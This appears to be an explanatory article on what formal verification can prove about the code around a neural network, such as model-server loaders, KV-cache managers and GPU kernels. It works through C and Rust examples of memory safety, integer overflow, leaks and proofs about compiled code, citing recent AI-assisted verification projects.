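# What can be formally proved about the software around a neural network: memory safety, bounded running time and equivalence to a reference

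## Which code surrounds a neural network, and what does it mean to prove something about it?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification on every input the specification allows. A running neural network has two parts to verify. The first is the learned function, which maps inputs to outputs and is determined by the weights, a file of numbers produced by training. The second is the ordinary code that loads the weights, arranges the arithmetic and runs it, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Proofs about this code can establish narrow facts: that it never accesses memory not allocated to it, that it finishes within a known time, and that a fast version computes the same function as a simple one.

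### One request through a model server

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 17 tokens (word fragments) to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces such a request through the code as of August 2025.

Before the request arrives, a loader reads the model file, which typically starts with a header listing each array's name, shape and number format, followed by the raw numbers. The loader uses the header to work out how much memory it needs, and copies the numbers to the GPU. A compiler may then turn the Python description of the network into faster code for that GPU. Next, vLLM makes a trial run to measure how much GPU memory remains, and sets that memory aside for the KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results, the "key" and "value" vectors, for tokens the network has already processed, so that the network doesn't have to recompute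 them for each new token.

When the prompt comes in, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The scheduler puts the request in a queue and chooses at each step which requests share the next run of the network. The cache manager allocates the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks, and a block table records which blocks belong to which request.

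The GPU kernels run next. These are functions that thousands of GPU threads execute at once. They multiply vectors by the weights, use the block table to find the vectors of earlier tokens, and produce a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A sampler uses these scores to pick one token, and the tokenizer's tables turn it into text. The loop repeats until the sampler picks an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit. The cache manager then reclaims the blocks.

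Two more layers, the GPU driver and the operating system, lie underneath. The driver reserves memory on the device, finishes translating GPU kernels into machine code where that is still necessary, and queues the work. The operating system opens the model file, carries the network traffic and keeps the server's memory separate from other programs' memory.

All of this code treats the weights as data, just as a spreadsheet program treats the figures in a spreadsheet. An operator can replace one set of weights with another of the same shape without changing the server's code. Python's older pickle format is a partial exception, because a pickle file can contain instructions that the loader executes. The weights still influence what the server does, since they affect which token the sampler picks and therefore when a reply ends. A proof about the code that covers every token the sampler could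 pick holds for any weights.

Faults in the surrounding code can make a good model produce wrong output, often without a visible failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, collected 929 bugs from five engines and traced them to 28 root causes. Over 35% of these bugs caused no crash, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), but had symptoms such as wrong outputs or hangs. The cache manager can fail in this way. It is in effect a memory allocator, as Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVGuard*, and it works inside one large region that the driver handed over at start-up. In a bug from SGLang, another open-source server, the cache manager released a block while the cache still listed it as holding the start of an earlier prompt. In Cheong and colleagues' example, a new request overwrites the vectors for "It is" with those for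 "I see", and every later prompt that begins "It is" then reads the wrong vectors. Nothing crashes, because all the addresses lie inside the region the server owns. Cheong and colleagues' tool, which checks a running server and proves nothing in advance, covers 29 known bugs of this kind in vLLM and SGLang, and it found 8 new ones.

### A layer in C

A real server is too large to work through here, but one layer of a small network is enough to show what a proof involves. The layer computes y = max(0, Wx + b). It multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, adds an offset b, and replaces negative results with zero.

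```c
void layer(int m, int n, const float *W, const float *x,
           const float *b, float *y)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
        float s = b[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
            s += W[i*n + j] * x[j];
        y[i] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
    }
}
```

The matrix has m rows and n columns and is stored row by row, so the weight in row i and column j is at position i·n + j, counting from zero. For W = [[1, −2, 3], [0, 1, −1]], x = [1, 2, 3] and b = [0, 0], the first row gives 1 − 4 + 9 = 6. The second gives 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0, so y = [6, 0].

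### Tests, proofs and specifications

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The calculation above is a test, and `layer` passes it. If a programmer passes the same array as both x and y to save memory, the function overwrites the first entry of x with 6 before it starts the second row. The test still passes, because the second row multiplies that entry by zero and the function returns [6, 0]. If that weight were 1 instead of 0, the correct second output would still be 0 (1 + 2 − 3), but the function would return 5 (6 + 2 − 3).

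Production software shows the same pattern. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether servers return bit-for-bit identical logits for the same prompt, however the server batches it, splits it or reuses cached work. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's "batch-invariant" mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, the same mode with the same attention code matched in none of the 90 comparisons that split a prompt into chunks, and in only 5 of the 384 that compared token-by-token generation with processing the same text in one go. Qin and colleagues note that such a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. Still, the Llama results alone would have been misleading about Gemma.

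A proof covers every permitted input, and it often establishes a statement that a test checks for only a few. For example, a test might check that decoding an encoded message returns the original for several messages, while the corresponding theorem states that this holds for all messages. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this as "turning tests into proofs" and reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The word "proof" also has a different use in AI. The cryptographic proofs in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) certify that a particular response came from the model the provider had committed to, but they don't establish whether the serving code is free of bugs.

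A proof, unlike a test, requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) list some of the decisions needed to specify a queue that several threads share: whether the property is memory safety or first-in-first-out order, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations are indivisible. A specification covers only what its author put into it. Qin and colleagues went on to build a server, Vosti, and proved that its logits do not depend on batching or caching, but they point out that a server that always returned zeros would meet the same specification.

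For `layer`, the specification begins with conditions on the caller. The sizes m and n are positive. The arrays W, x and b contain m·n, n and m initialised numbers, and y has room for m. The array y overlaps none of the others, which excludes the memory-saving trick above. Finally, m·n fits into a C integer, since otherwise the index calculation could overflow, and overflow is undefined behaviour, an operation for which the language promises nothing. Under these conditions one can state three properties:

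- Bounds: at every array access, 0 ≤ i < m, 0 ≤ j < n and 0 ≤ i·n + j < m·n, as far as the access uses these indices.
- Time: for all sizes up to fixed limits M and N, all array contents and every starting state of the processor, the function finishes within T cycles.
- Output: when the function returns, yᵢ = max(0, bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ) for every row i.

The function doesn't allocate or free memory, so the bounds property and the caller's conditions together give full memory safety: the program never reads or writes outside memory it owns, never uses freed memory and never reads uninitialised memory. A T that satisfies the time property is a worst-case execution time (WCET) for one type of processor. An empty function body would satisfy the bounds and time properties, and only the output property excludes it. As written, the output property assumes exact arithmetic. The small whole numbers in the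 example cause no rounding, but ordinary floating-point inputs do, and for those the equation needs a tolerance or a fixed order of operations.

A fourth property, and the one users care about most, is that the output is a good decision. For example, the two outputs could be a car's scores for braking and driving on, where the higher score wins. With [6, 0] the car brakes. Swapping the two rows of W changes the output to [0, 6], so the car drives on, which is wrong if braking is right in this situation. The code has not changed, and the proofs of bounds, time and output hold in both cases because they cover every W. Properties that the code has for all weights therefore cannot establish that a decision is good.

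Fixing the weights also makes it possible to prove theorems about the learned function. The best-known kind is robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines it to mean that whenever an input x lies within ε of a given input, the output f(x) lies within δ of the original output. For the original W, if each entry of x moves by at most 0.1, the first score moves by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6 and the second stays at 0, so the car still brakes. With other weights, the same code might fail that requirement.

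Even this leaves open whether braking was right. Engineers can sometimes define part of what makes a network's output good. They required, for example, that a neural network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such rules depend on inputs with a plain physical meaning, like distance and speed. Nobody has a formula for good advice from a chatbot, and in most applications, as Cordeiro and colleagues observe, even the inputs a network will receive have no precise mathematical definition.

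### How the tools work

Type systems provide the proofs that take the least effort. A type is a label on a value, and the compiler checks before the program runs that every operation receives values with suitable labels. In C, the type of W records that it points to floating-point numbers but not how many there are, so the compiler accepts `W[i*n + j]` whatever the value of i. Richer types can rule out invalid indices by attaching a condition, such as "an integer i with 0 ≤ i < m". Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, favours liquid types, which restrict these conditions to ones a solver can check automatically. Liquid types can also track the state of an object and reject a program that reads from a file after closing it. Because of the restriction, some properties cannot be expressed as liquid types.

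Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, instead of on the values themselves. For the 2-by-3 layer, i lies in [0, 1] and j in [0, 2], so 3i + j lies in [0, 5]. The six entries of W occupy exactly those positions, so this shows that every access to W is within bounds without multiplying any weights. The descriptions include every value that can occur, so a sound analysis misses no error of the kind it looks for. They may also include impossible values, which can cause false alarms. For example, if k lies in [0, 2], an interval analysis puts k − k in [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. Vosti's verifier for GPU kernels uses finer descriptions, which track the regions of an array that must contain zero, one or negative infinity. This is enough to show that later tokens cannot affect the result for an earlier one.

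Deductive verification requires more work from the programmer, who writes the conditions the caller must meet and the required result next to the code. The programmer also writes a loop invariant for each loop, which is a statement that holds before and after every pass. In the inner loop of `layer`, the invariant is that s equals bᵢ plus the first j products of row i. It holds at the start, when j = 0 and s = bᵢ. Each pass adds the next product to s, which preserves the invariant. When the loop ends, j equals n, so s is the complete sum. In the first row of the example, s takes the values 0, 1, −3 and 6.

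The verification tool turns these claims into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula with arithmetic can be satisfied. To prove that the access to W stays in bounds, the solver searches for a counterexample, which would be integers with 0 ≤ i < m, 0 ≤ j < n and i·n + j ≥ m·n. None exist, because i·n + j is at most (m − 1)·n + (n − 1) = m·n − 1. Solvers handle this reliably when n is a fixed number, but they can fail on a product of two unknowns, and then the programmer has to supply the intermediate step. These steps can make the proof much longer than the code. The part of Vosti that Qin and colleagues verified with Verus, a tool of this kind for Rust, has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof. Checking them takes 53 seconds on a large machine.

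In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program on variables instead of numbers. After three passes of the inner loop, s is the formula b₀ + W₀₀x₀ + W₀₁x₁ + W₀₂x₂, which stands for every possible input of that size. At the comparison `s > 0`, the run splits into one path for each answer, and an SMT solver can check the required property on each path. Two outputs give four paths and 4,096 outputs give 2 to the power of 4,096, so practical tools merge paths or limit the search. CBMC and ESBMC, two verifiers for C, use a closely related method called bounded model checking, in which they unroll each loop a fixed number of times and pass the whole program to a solver as one formula. The result covers all inputs up to the chosen size. Cordeiro and colleagues reported in 2025 that the scale and complexity of neural-network code were still a problem for such tools.

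Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are the most general of these tools. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. A proof by induction can cover a layer of any size, and a theorem can be about anything that mathematics can express, including the meaning of a whole programming language. Two landmarks are CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of C have been proved to meet their specification.

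The obstacle to proving software correct used to be the labour of writing the proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs for the CompCert compiler at eight times the length of the compiler itself. AI systems now do much of this writing. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that the work suits them because, although a model may well hallucinate a proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker can be small. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that to trust a result, users need to trust only Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs. Users can also export a proof and run it through independent checkers, two of which have themselves been proved correct.

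Every proof about software relies on things that it does not check but that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system. These are called the proof's trusted computing base. For a proof about the C source of `layer`, they include the specification, the proof checker, the C compiler and the processor. A fault in any of these can make the program misbehave even though the proof is valid.

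The size of the trusted base depends on the level at which the proof begins. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved facts about the machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal, so they did not have to trust the compiler. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for proving facts about compiled x86 programs. Vosti's proofs are about source code, written in Rust and in the GPU language Triton. The trusted base therefore still includes the Triton compiler, the GPU, and the link between the proof about the server and the proofs about its GPU kernels.

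## How is ordinary code proved free of memory errors, and how far has this been carried?

A proof of memory safety must cover every memory access in a program. For a function as small as `layer`, the proof fits on a page.

### Proving the layer safe

The function accesses four arrays, as `b[i]`, `x[j]`, `y[i]` and `W[i*n + j]`. At each access, the proof must establish the bounds property from the specification.

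Each loop needs an invariant, which is 0 ≤ i ≤ m for the outer loop and 0 ≤ j ≤ n for the inner loop. Both include the upper limit because an invariant must still hold after the final pass, when i has reached m or j has reached n. The outer invariant holds at the start because i = 0 and m is positive. Each pass runs only if `i < m`, so i + 1 ≤ m and the invariant still holds after i increases by one. Inside the loop, the invariant and the test together give 0 ≤ i < m, so `b[i]` and `y[i]` are within bounds. The same argument for j shows that `x[j]` is within bounds.

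For the access to W, these limits give the earlier bound i·n + j ≤ m·n − 1. The bound also rules out overflow in the index arithmetic, because m·n fits in a C integer and both i·n and i·n + j are smaller than m·n.

The last thing to prove is that every value is initialised before it is read. The caller guarantees this for W, x and b. The variable s gets its first value from `b[i]` before the inner loop reads it, and the function writes y but never reads it.

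If the programmer had written `j <= n` in the inner loop, the loop condition would guarantee only j ≤ n, which is too weak to prove that `x[j]` is within bounds, and the solver would return the counterexample j = n. A test run could easily miss this mistake. In the 2-by-3 example, the first row would read one number beyond the end of x and multiply it by W[3], which is within W and holds 0. The second row would read beyond the end of both arrays. If the memory there contained zeros, the function would still return [6, 0].

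### A size that wraps to zero

A C pointer carries no length, so `layer` cannot check that W really has room for m·n numbers. The code that calls it has to guarantee this, and in a model server that means the loader. Here is a simple one, which receives m and n from the header of a model file:

```c
float *load(FILE *f, uint32_t m, uint32_t n)
{
    uint32_t size = 4 * m * n;
    float *W = malloc(size);
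    if (W == NULL) return NULL;
    if (fread(W, 4, m * n, f) != m * n) return NULL;
    return W;
}
```

Suppose the header declares a matrix of 32,768 (2¹⁵) rows and as many columns. The matrix has 2³⁰ entries of 4 bytes each, so it needs 2³² bytes. A 32-bit unsigned integer keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², so `size` becomes 0. Common C libraries return a non-null pointer for a zero-byte allocation, so the check on the next line passes. `fread` then copies as many bytes as the file supplies, up to 4 GiB, into memory outside the allocation. Whoever made the file chooses those bytes. Security researchers have reported faults of this kind in real model loaders.

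The proof about `layer` doesn't rule out any of this. The product m·n is 2³⁰, which fits in a C integer, and every index is smaller than m·n. But the proof relies on the caller to ensure that W has room for m·n numbers, and here it doesn't.

A proof about `load` can also miss the fault if the verification tool treats C's integers as mathematical integers, because 4·m·n is then 2³² and `malloc` appears to return a large enough block. Checking the multiplication for undefined behaviour doesn't reveal the fault either, because C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap around.

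A tool also cannot forbid wrapping altogether, because some correct programs depend on it. Andrews and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Formalizing CPython*. A function in CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, computes the length of a range as 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step in unsigned arithmetic. For a range from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 in steps of one, the length is 2⁶⁴ − 1, which is too large for a signed 64-bit integer. The unsigned calculation wraps at an intermediate step but still gives the right answer. An AI agent wrote a copy of this function in Lean in which the operations explicitly wrap past 2⁶⁴, so a theorem about the copy has to account for the wrapping.

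The loader needs a check before it multiplies:

```c
if (m == 0 || n == 0 || n > UINT32_MAX / 4 / m) return NULL;
```

For 32,768 rows, this allows at most 32,767 columns. In general, it ensures that 4·m·n is at most 2³² − 1, so `size` does not wrap, and the prover can use the fact that W has room for m·n numbers, established at `malloc`, when it checks the call of `layer`. Rejecting only a size of 0 would not be enough, because the size of a 32,769 by 32,768 matrix wraps to 131,072 bytes, which is room for a single row. 64-bit sizes can wrap too. A 2³¹ by 2³¹ matrix needs 2⁶⁴ bytes, which wraps to 0.

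### Ownership types and unsafe Rust

The Rust compiler does much of this work. Every value has one owner, and the compiler inserts the code that frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through any number of read-only references or one writable reference, but not both at once. No reference may outlive the value. These rules prevent access to freed memory and require few or no annotations. They also rule out calling `layer` with the same array as both x and y, since that would need a read-only and a writable reference to the array at the same time.

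Rust instead checks each array index against the array's length while the program runs, unless the compiler can show that the check is unnecessary. An out-of-range index stops the program, so in a Rust version of the loader, a wrapped size would cause a crash instead of overwriting memory. That is memory-safe, but one malformed file could still crash a server. Ruling out the crash as well requires proving the same inequalities as in C.

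The compiler cannot check some operations, such as calling a GPU driver written in C, following a raw pointer or reading an array without the bounds comparison. Rust permits them only in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for their correctness. A programmer who wants a faster inner loop might compare the length of W with m·n once and then read without further checks. With 32-bit sizes and a matrix of 65,536 by 65,536, m·n is 2³², which wraps to 0 in a default optimised build. An empty array then passes the comparison, and every read falls outside it.

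The project behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026) attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code, and notes that programmers document the conditions for its safety only in comments. With Google's *anneal*, developers write these conditions as Lean specifications next to the Rust code. For an unsafe operation that the tool can't analyze, the developer states what must hold before and after it. The tool treats that statement as an axiom, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

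Anneal builds on Aeneas, a translator from safe Rust to Lean. Rust's ownership rules make this translation fairly simple. Because nothing else can read y while `layer` writes to it, the translated function can take the old array and return a new one, and proofs don't have to account for other code seeing the change. Microsoft is using Aeneas on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. According to the Lean project, the proofs cover the code as the engineers wrote it, without restricting them to a special subset of Rust.

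Ayoun, Denis and colleagues divide the work the same way in *A Hybrid Approach to Semi-automated Rust Verification*. An automatic verifier checks safe Rust, and their tool Gillian-Rust checks the unsafe parts with more guidance from the user. Gillian-Rust uses separation logic, a way of reasoning about which code owns which memory.

The most widely used unsafe Rust code is in the standard library. Almost every Rust program uses the library's growable arrays, which contain unsafe blocks. Hugging Face's tokenizers and safetensors libraries, which many model servers use to split text and read weights, depend on them too. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a campaign that offered financial rewards for proofs about this code. One of its tools generated 16,748 harnesses, small programs that call a library function with arbitrary inputs. Of these, 4,645 were for unsafe functions and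 1,126 for safe functions built on unsafe code. The tools verified 11,970 harnesses, or 71%. The proofs exclude certain classes of undefined behaviour and don't show that the functions return the right results.

Programmers also normally use harnesses of this kind with *Kani*, a bounded model checker for Rust. Kani checks for arithmetic overflow by default, so it would report the multiplication in a Rust version of `load` even if the programmer had not considered overflow. Like other bounded model checkers, it covers inputs only up to a chosen size. To cover larger inputs, the programmer has to supply contracts and loop invariants, much as in C.

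### Contracts for C operators

Much inference code is in C and C++, which have no ownership rules to build on. There the programmer writes the conditions down as a contract. Frama-C, a verification tool for C, reads contracts from comments. This one covers part of what `layer` needs:

```c
/*@ requires 0 < m && 0 < n && m*n <= INT_MAX;
    requires \valid_read(W + (0 .. m*n - 1));
    requires \valid(y + (0 .. m - 1));
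    requires \separated(y + (0 .. m - 1), x + (0 .. n - 1));
    assigns y[0 .. m - 1]; */
```

The third and fourth lines specify that the function may write m numbers at y, and that this area doesn't overlap x. The last line specifies that the function changes nothing else. Arithmetic in these comments uses mathematical integers, so the product `m*n` in the first line cannot wrap around.

Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro applied this method to neural-network code in a student project, *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*. ONNX is a standard format that describes a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, that compute new arrays from input arrays. For each operator, they wrote a mathematical definition in the tool Why3, generated C code from it and added Frama-C contracts to the C code. The contracts must not allow any case that the Why3 definition forbids.

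Such conditions can be complicated even for an operator that does no arithmetic. Reshape, for example, rearranges the same numbers into new dimensions. A −1 in the requested shape means "work this dimension out", so reshaping a 4 by 6 array to (3, −1) makes it 3 by 8. A 0 means "copy this dimension from the input", unless the `allowzero` setting is on. Sá and colleagues' contract permits at most one −1 and requires the total number of elements to stay the same. If an implementation got that total wrong, the next operator would read beyond the end of the array.

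They proved that the C code for three operators, Clip, Where and MatMul, is memory-safe and computes what each operator's definition requires. They also proved that LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that recognises handwritten digits, passes data safely from each layer to the next. Frama-C proved all 325 proof obligations, taking under a second each on average. The result holds for any valid input size, not only the usual 28 by 28 pixels.

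The LeNet-5 proof is weaker than "100% proved" suggests. It represents each operator by a contract without any code, and Frama-C checks that every contract provides what the next one requires. Some operators, including the convolutions that perform most of LeNet-5's computation, have no proved C code, so their memory safety still depends on the eventual code meeting its contract. The formula for a convolution's output size is an axiom, so the proof would not reveal a mistake in it. Frama-C also could not track memory allocation through deep chains of calls, so the caller supplies all 27 intermediate arrays already allocated. The proof therefore does not cover the size calculation that went wrong in `load`.

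Proof assistants can handle more complicated C, but the proofs are longer. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, proved the memory safety of 22 functions in a widely used decompression library where an attacker had inserted a backdoor in 2024. AI agents wrote the proofs in Rocq, while people controlled the specifications. The agents needed 1,595 sessions for `lzma_decode`. The work also exposed undefined behaviour in the decoder for the raw LZMA1 format, on a path with no input. As with LeNet-5, the theorems assume contracts for some functions that the proved code calls.

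### Memory leaks

The loader also has a memory leak. If the file ends early, `fread` delivers fewer than m·n numbers, and `load` returns NULL without freeing W. The program has lost its only pointer to the block and can never release it. A server that retries a damaged 1 GB file a hundred times would leak 100 GB. A proof of memory safety still succeeds, because the program makes no forbidden access.

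Rust would free the block automatically in this case, but safe Rust programs can still leak memory. Programs that need several owners for one value can use a reference-counted pointer, which frees the value when the count of owners falls to zero. If two such values point to each other, each keeps the other's count at one even after the rest of the program has dropped both, so Rust never frees them. The standard library also has a safe function, `mem::forget`, that discards a value without running its clean-up code.

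Shortly before version 1.0 in 2015, Rust's developers decided that safe code may leak, which means that clean-up code may never run. Unsafe blocks therefore cannot depend on clean-up to keep memory safe. A library function for starting threads had relied on clean-up code to wait for each thread to finish. Safe code could skip this step by placing the object that triggered it in a cycle of reference-counted pointers, and the thread would go on using memory that the program had already freed. The developers withdrew the function rather than restrict reference-counted pointers to prevent such cycles.

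Leak freedom therefore needs its own specification, and separation logic provides a direct way to write one. Its formulas describe the memory that a piece of code owns. The formula emp means that the code owns nothing. The formula block(p, s) means that it owns an allocated block of s bytes starting at p. P ∗ Q means that it owns the memory described by P and, separately, the memory described by Q, with no overlap between them. The rules for allocating and freeing then have the form {before} code {after}:

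- {emp} p = malloc(s) {block(p, s), or p = NULL and emp}
- {block(p, s)} free(p) {emp}

Under the frame rule, a proof remains valid when the program owns additional memory that the code doesn't touch. This makes it possible to prove each function separately.

Leaving the file itself aside, the specification of `load` starts with emp. The function must either return NULL with emp, or return W with block(W, 4·m·n) and every number filled in. On the path for a truncated file, the program still owns block(W, size) at `return NULL`, where the specification requires emp. Only the rule for `free` turns block(W, size) into emp, so the proof fails until the programmer adds `free(W)`. The specification also exposes the wrapped size, because after `malloc(0)` the program owns only block(W, 0), but `fread` requires ownership of 4·m·n bytes. If a whole program starts and ends with emp, it has freed all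 the memory it allocated.

This conclusion depends on whether the logic lets a proof drop a formula it no longer needs. Some versions of separation logic do, including the usual form of Iris, which underlies RustBelt, a machine-checked proof about Rust's type system. Dropping block(W, size) cannot cause a bad access, so the rule is sound for memory safety, and it shortens many proofs. But with this rule, a proof about a leaking program can also end with emp, so proving leak freedom requires either extra bookkeeping or a version of the logic without the rule.

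A model server runs for months, so a theorem about its final state is of little use. A better specification for the cache manager is an invariant on the pool of KV-cache blocks: at every step, each block is either free, in use by a current request or deliberately kept for reuse. When the 17-token request from the earlier example ends, its two blocks must become free or reusable. Ordinary leak detectors miss blocks that are never released, because the cache manager keeps its one large region of memory allocated the whole time. The invariant still allows a request to keep its blocks forever if the scheduler never marks it as finished.

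### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about machine code avoids having to trust the compiler. It uses a model of the processor that defines exactly how each instruction changes registers and memory. In such a model, 32-bit multiplication gives the product modulo 2³², so the proof has to account for the wrapped size in `load` and cannot treat integers as unbounded. But machine code has no arrays, and a read just past the end of W returns whatever lies there, so the specification has to define which addresses belong to which block.

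The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core, first verified its C code and then extended the proof to machine code. They reported in 2009 that the proof about its 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years, of which 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Even by the lower figure, they verified only about 800 lines per person-year, a rate that made verification impractical for almost all software. However, the proof establishes much more than memory safety, since it shows that the code does what its specification requires.

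The compiler could still have bugs, or its developers could have understood the C language differently from seL4's developers. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) describes a further proof that removed both risks on RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof connects the compiled program to the C code, so everything proved about the C also holds for the executable.

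In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about compiled code on a much larger scale. They started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source libraries. In fuzzing, a program generates inputs, passes them to an entry point in the library and checks for crashes. A fuzz test needs no expected output because it checks only that nothing goes wrong, and this requirement is easy to state as a theorem.

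EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs compiled for RISC-V exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote these proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. People have to read only the theorem statements and the model of the processor and operating system.

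Trying to prove these theorems uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. Claude also wrote fixes. A program with such a bug can't satisfy the theorem, so when the original code was faulty, only a repaired version can be proved correct in this sense. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and the parts that people have to trust, and has invited others to check them.

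The loader illustrates how fuzzing can miss such bugs. Suppose `load` checked that m·n fits into a C integer before computing the wrapped size. The fault would occur only when m·n lies between 2³⁰ and 2³¹. If a test picks m and n uniformly from all 32-bit numbers, about one pair in 770 million falls into that range. Real fuzzers do better because they favour boundary values and inputs that reach new code, but they can still miss a narrow range that a theorem about every input would cover.

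These results depend on the choice of entry point. If the entry point is a fuzz test that never calls a certain function, the theorem doesn't cover that function. The model also assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program that contains all its libraries in one file. OpenNET lists errors from multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among those the model leaves out. The theorem as stated doesn't exclude memory leaks either, because a program that frees nothing can still exit normally.

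RISC-V is also a limitation, because most servers use x86 or ARM processors. Zellic took on x86 in September 2026, and its project, which Leip describes, gives an idea of how much harder x86 is. Zellic's programs use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas Anthropic and Theorem used the simpler musl. Before a plain C program reaches its `main` function, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function called during this startup has 14 instructions and 4 branches in musl. The version that glibc selects for the processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and uses AVX-512 instructions, which process many values at once.

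Zellic's first published theorem covers complete runs of one such program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. It assumes that the program runs on one specific processor in a single thread, and that every request to Linux for memory succeeds. It allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, but restricts what the program may do before crashing. Libraries that run neural networks on ordinary processors select hand-optimised AVX-512 code in much the same way, so a proof about them would face the same difficulty in their most important functions.

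### From general libraries to a model server

The libraries in Anthropic and Theorem's study are general-purpose software, not model servers, but parts of a server resemble them. A tokenizer and a model-file loader each turn bytes from outside into a data structure, as an XML parser does, and a fuzz test for either could become a theorem in the same way. The 64 MB limit would be ample for a prompt, and it would also cover a small malicious file whose header declares a 32,768 by 32,768 matrix. It would not cover loading a real language model, since eight billion two-byte weights take up 16 GB, 250 times the limit.

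vLLM's scheduler and cache manager are mostly written in Python, so their memory safety depends on CPython, an interpreter written in C. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review by a second agent, covering 16% of CPython and 10% of the interpreter's core. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

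The theorems hold for the Lean copies, and only testing connects the copies to the C code. Andrews and Zhang also leave out code they consider to have nothing to check, including memory bookkeeping. The project is a good way to find memory errors in CPython, but it does not prove that CPython is free of them.

Anthropic and Theorem tried replacing the C code instead. According to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved with Verus that it matches a formal description of CPython's behaviour. Python has no precise official definition, so that description could be wrong. To check it, they also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. A server could not simply switch to the new interpreter, because its Python code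 relies on C libraries and parts of the language that the interpreter does not support.

Even a perfect interpreter would not protect the memory on the GPU. Thousands of threads read and write the same arrays there at once, so a theorem about a single-threaded program doesn't apply.

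## How can thousands of GPU threads be proved not to interfere with one another?

A proof about a GPU kernel has to cover every memory access and every order in which thousands of threads could make them.

### Threads, blocks and barriers

A program that launches a GPU kernel sets how many threads will run it. They all execute the same code, and each thread uses its index to find its share of the data. On NVIDIA GPUs, 32 consecutive threads form a warp, and several warps form a block. Every thread can access global memory, the GPU's large main memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. The threads of a block also have a small, fast shared memory.

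The function `layer` becomes a GPU kernel if each thread computes one row:

```c
__global__ void layer_gpu(int m, int n, const float *W, const float *x,
                          const float *b, float *y)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < m) {
        float s = b[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
            s += W[i*n + j] * x[j];
        y[i] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
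    }
}
```

The first line of the body computes the row number from the block's number, the number of threads per block and the thread's position in its block. A matrix with 1,000 rows needs four blocks of 256 threads, or 1,024 threads in all. The test `i < m` stops the last 24 threads from accessing rows that don't exist.

The threads of this kernel cannot interfere with one another. They write only to y, which the caller must ensure overlaps no other array. Two threads could conflict only if they had the same i, which would mean 256q + r = 256q′ + r′ for block numbers q and q′ and positions r and r′ between 0 and 255. Dividing a number by 256 gives only one quotient and one remainder, so q = q′ and r = r′, and the two threads are the same thread.

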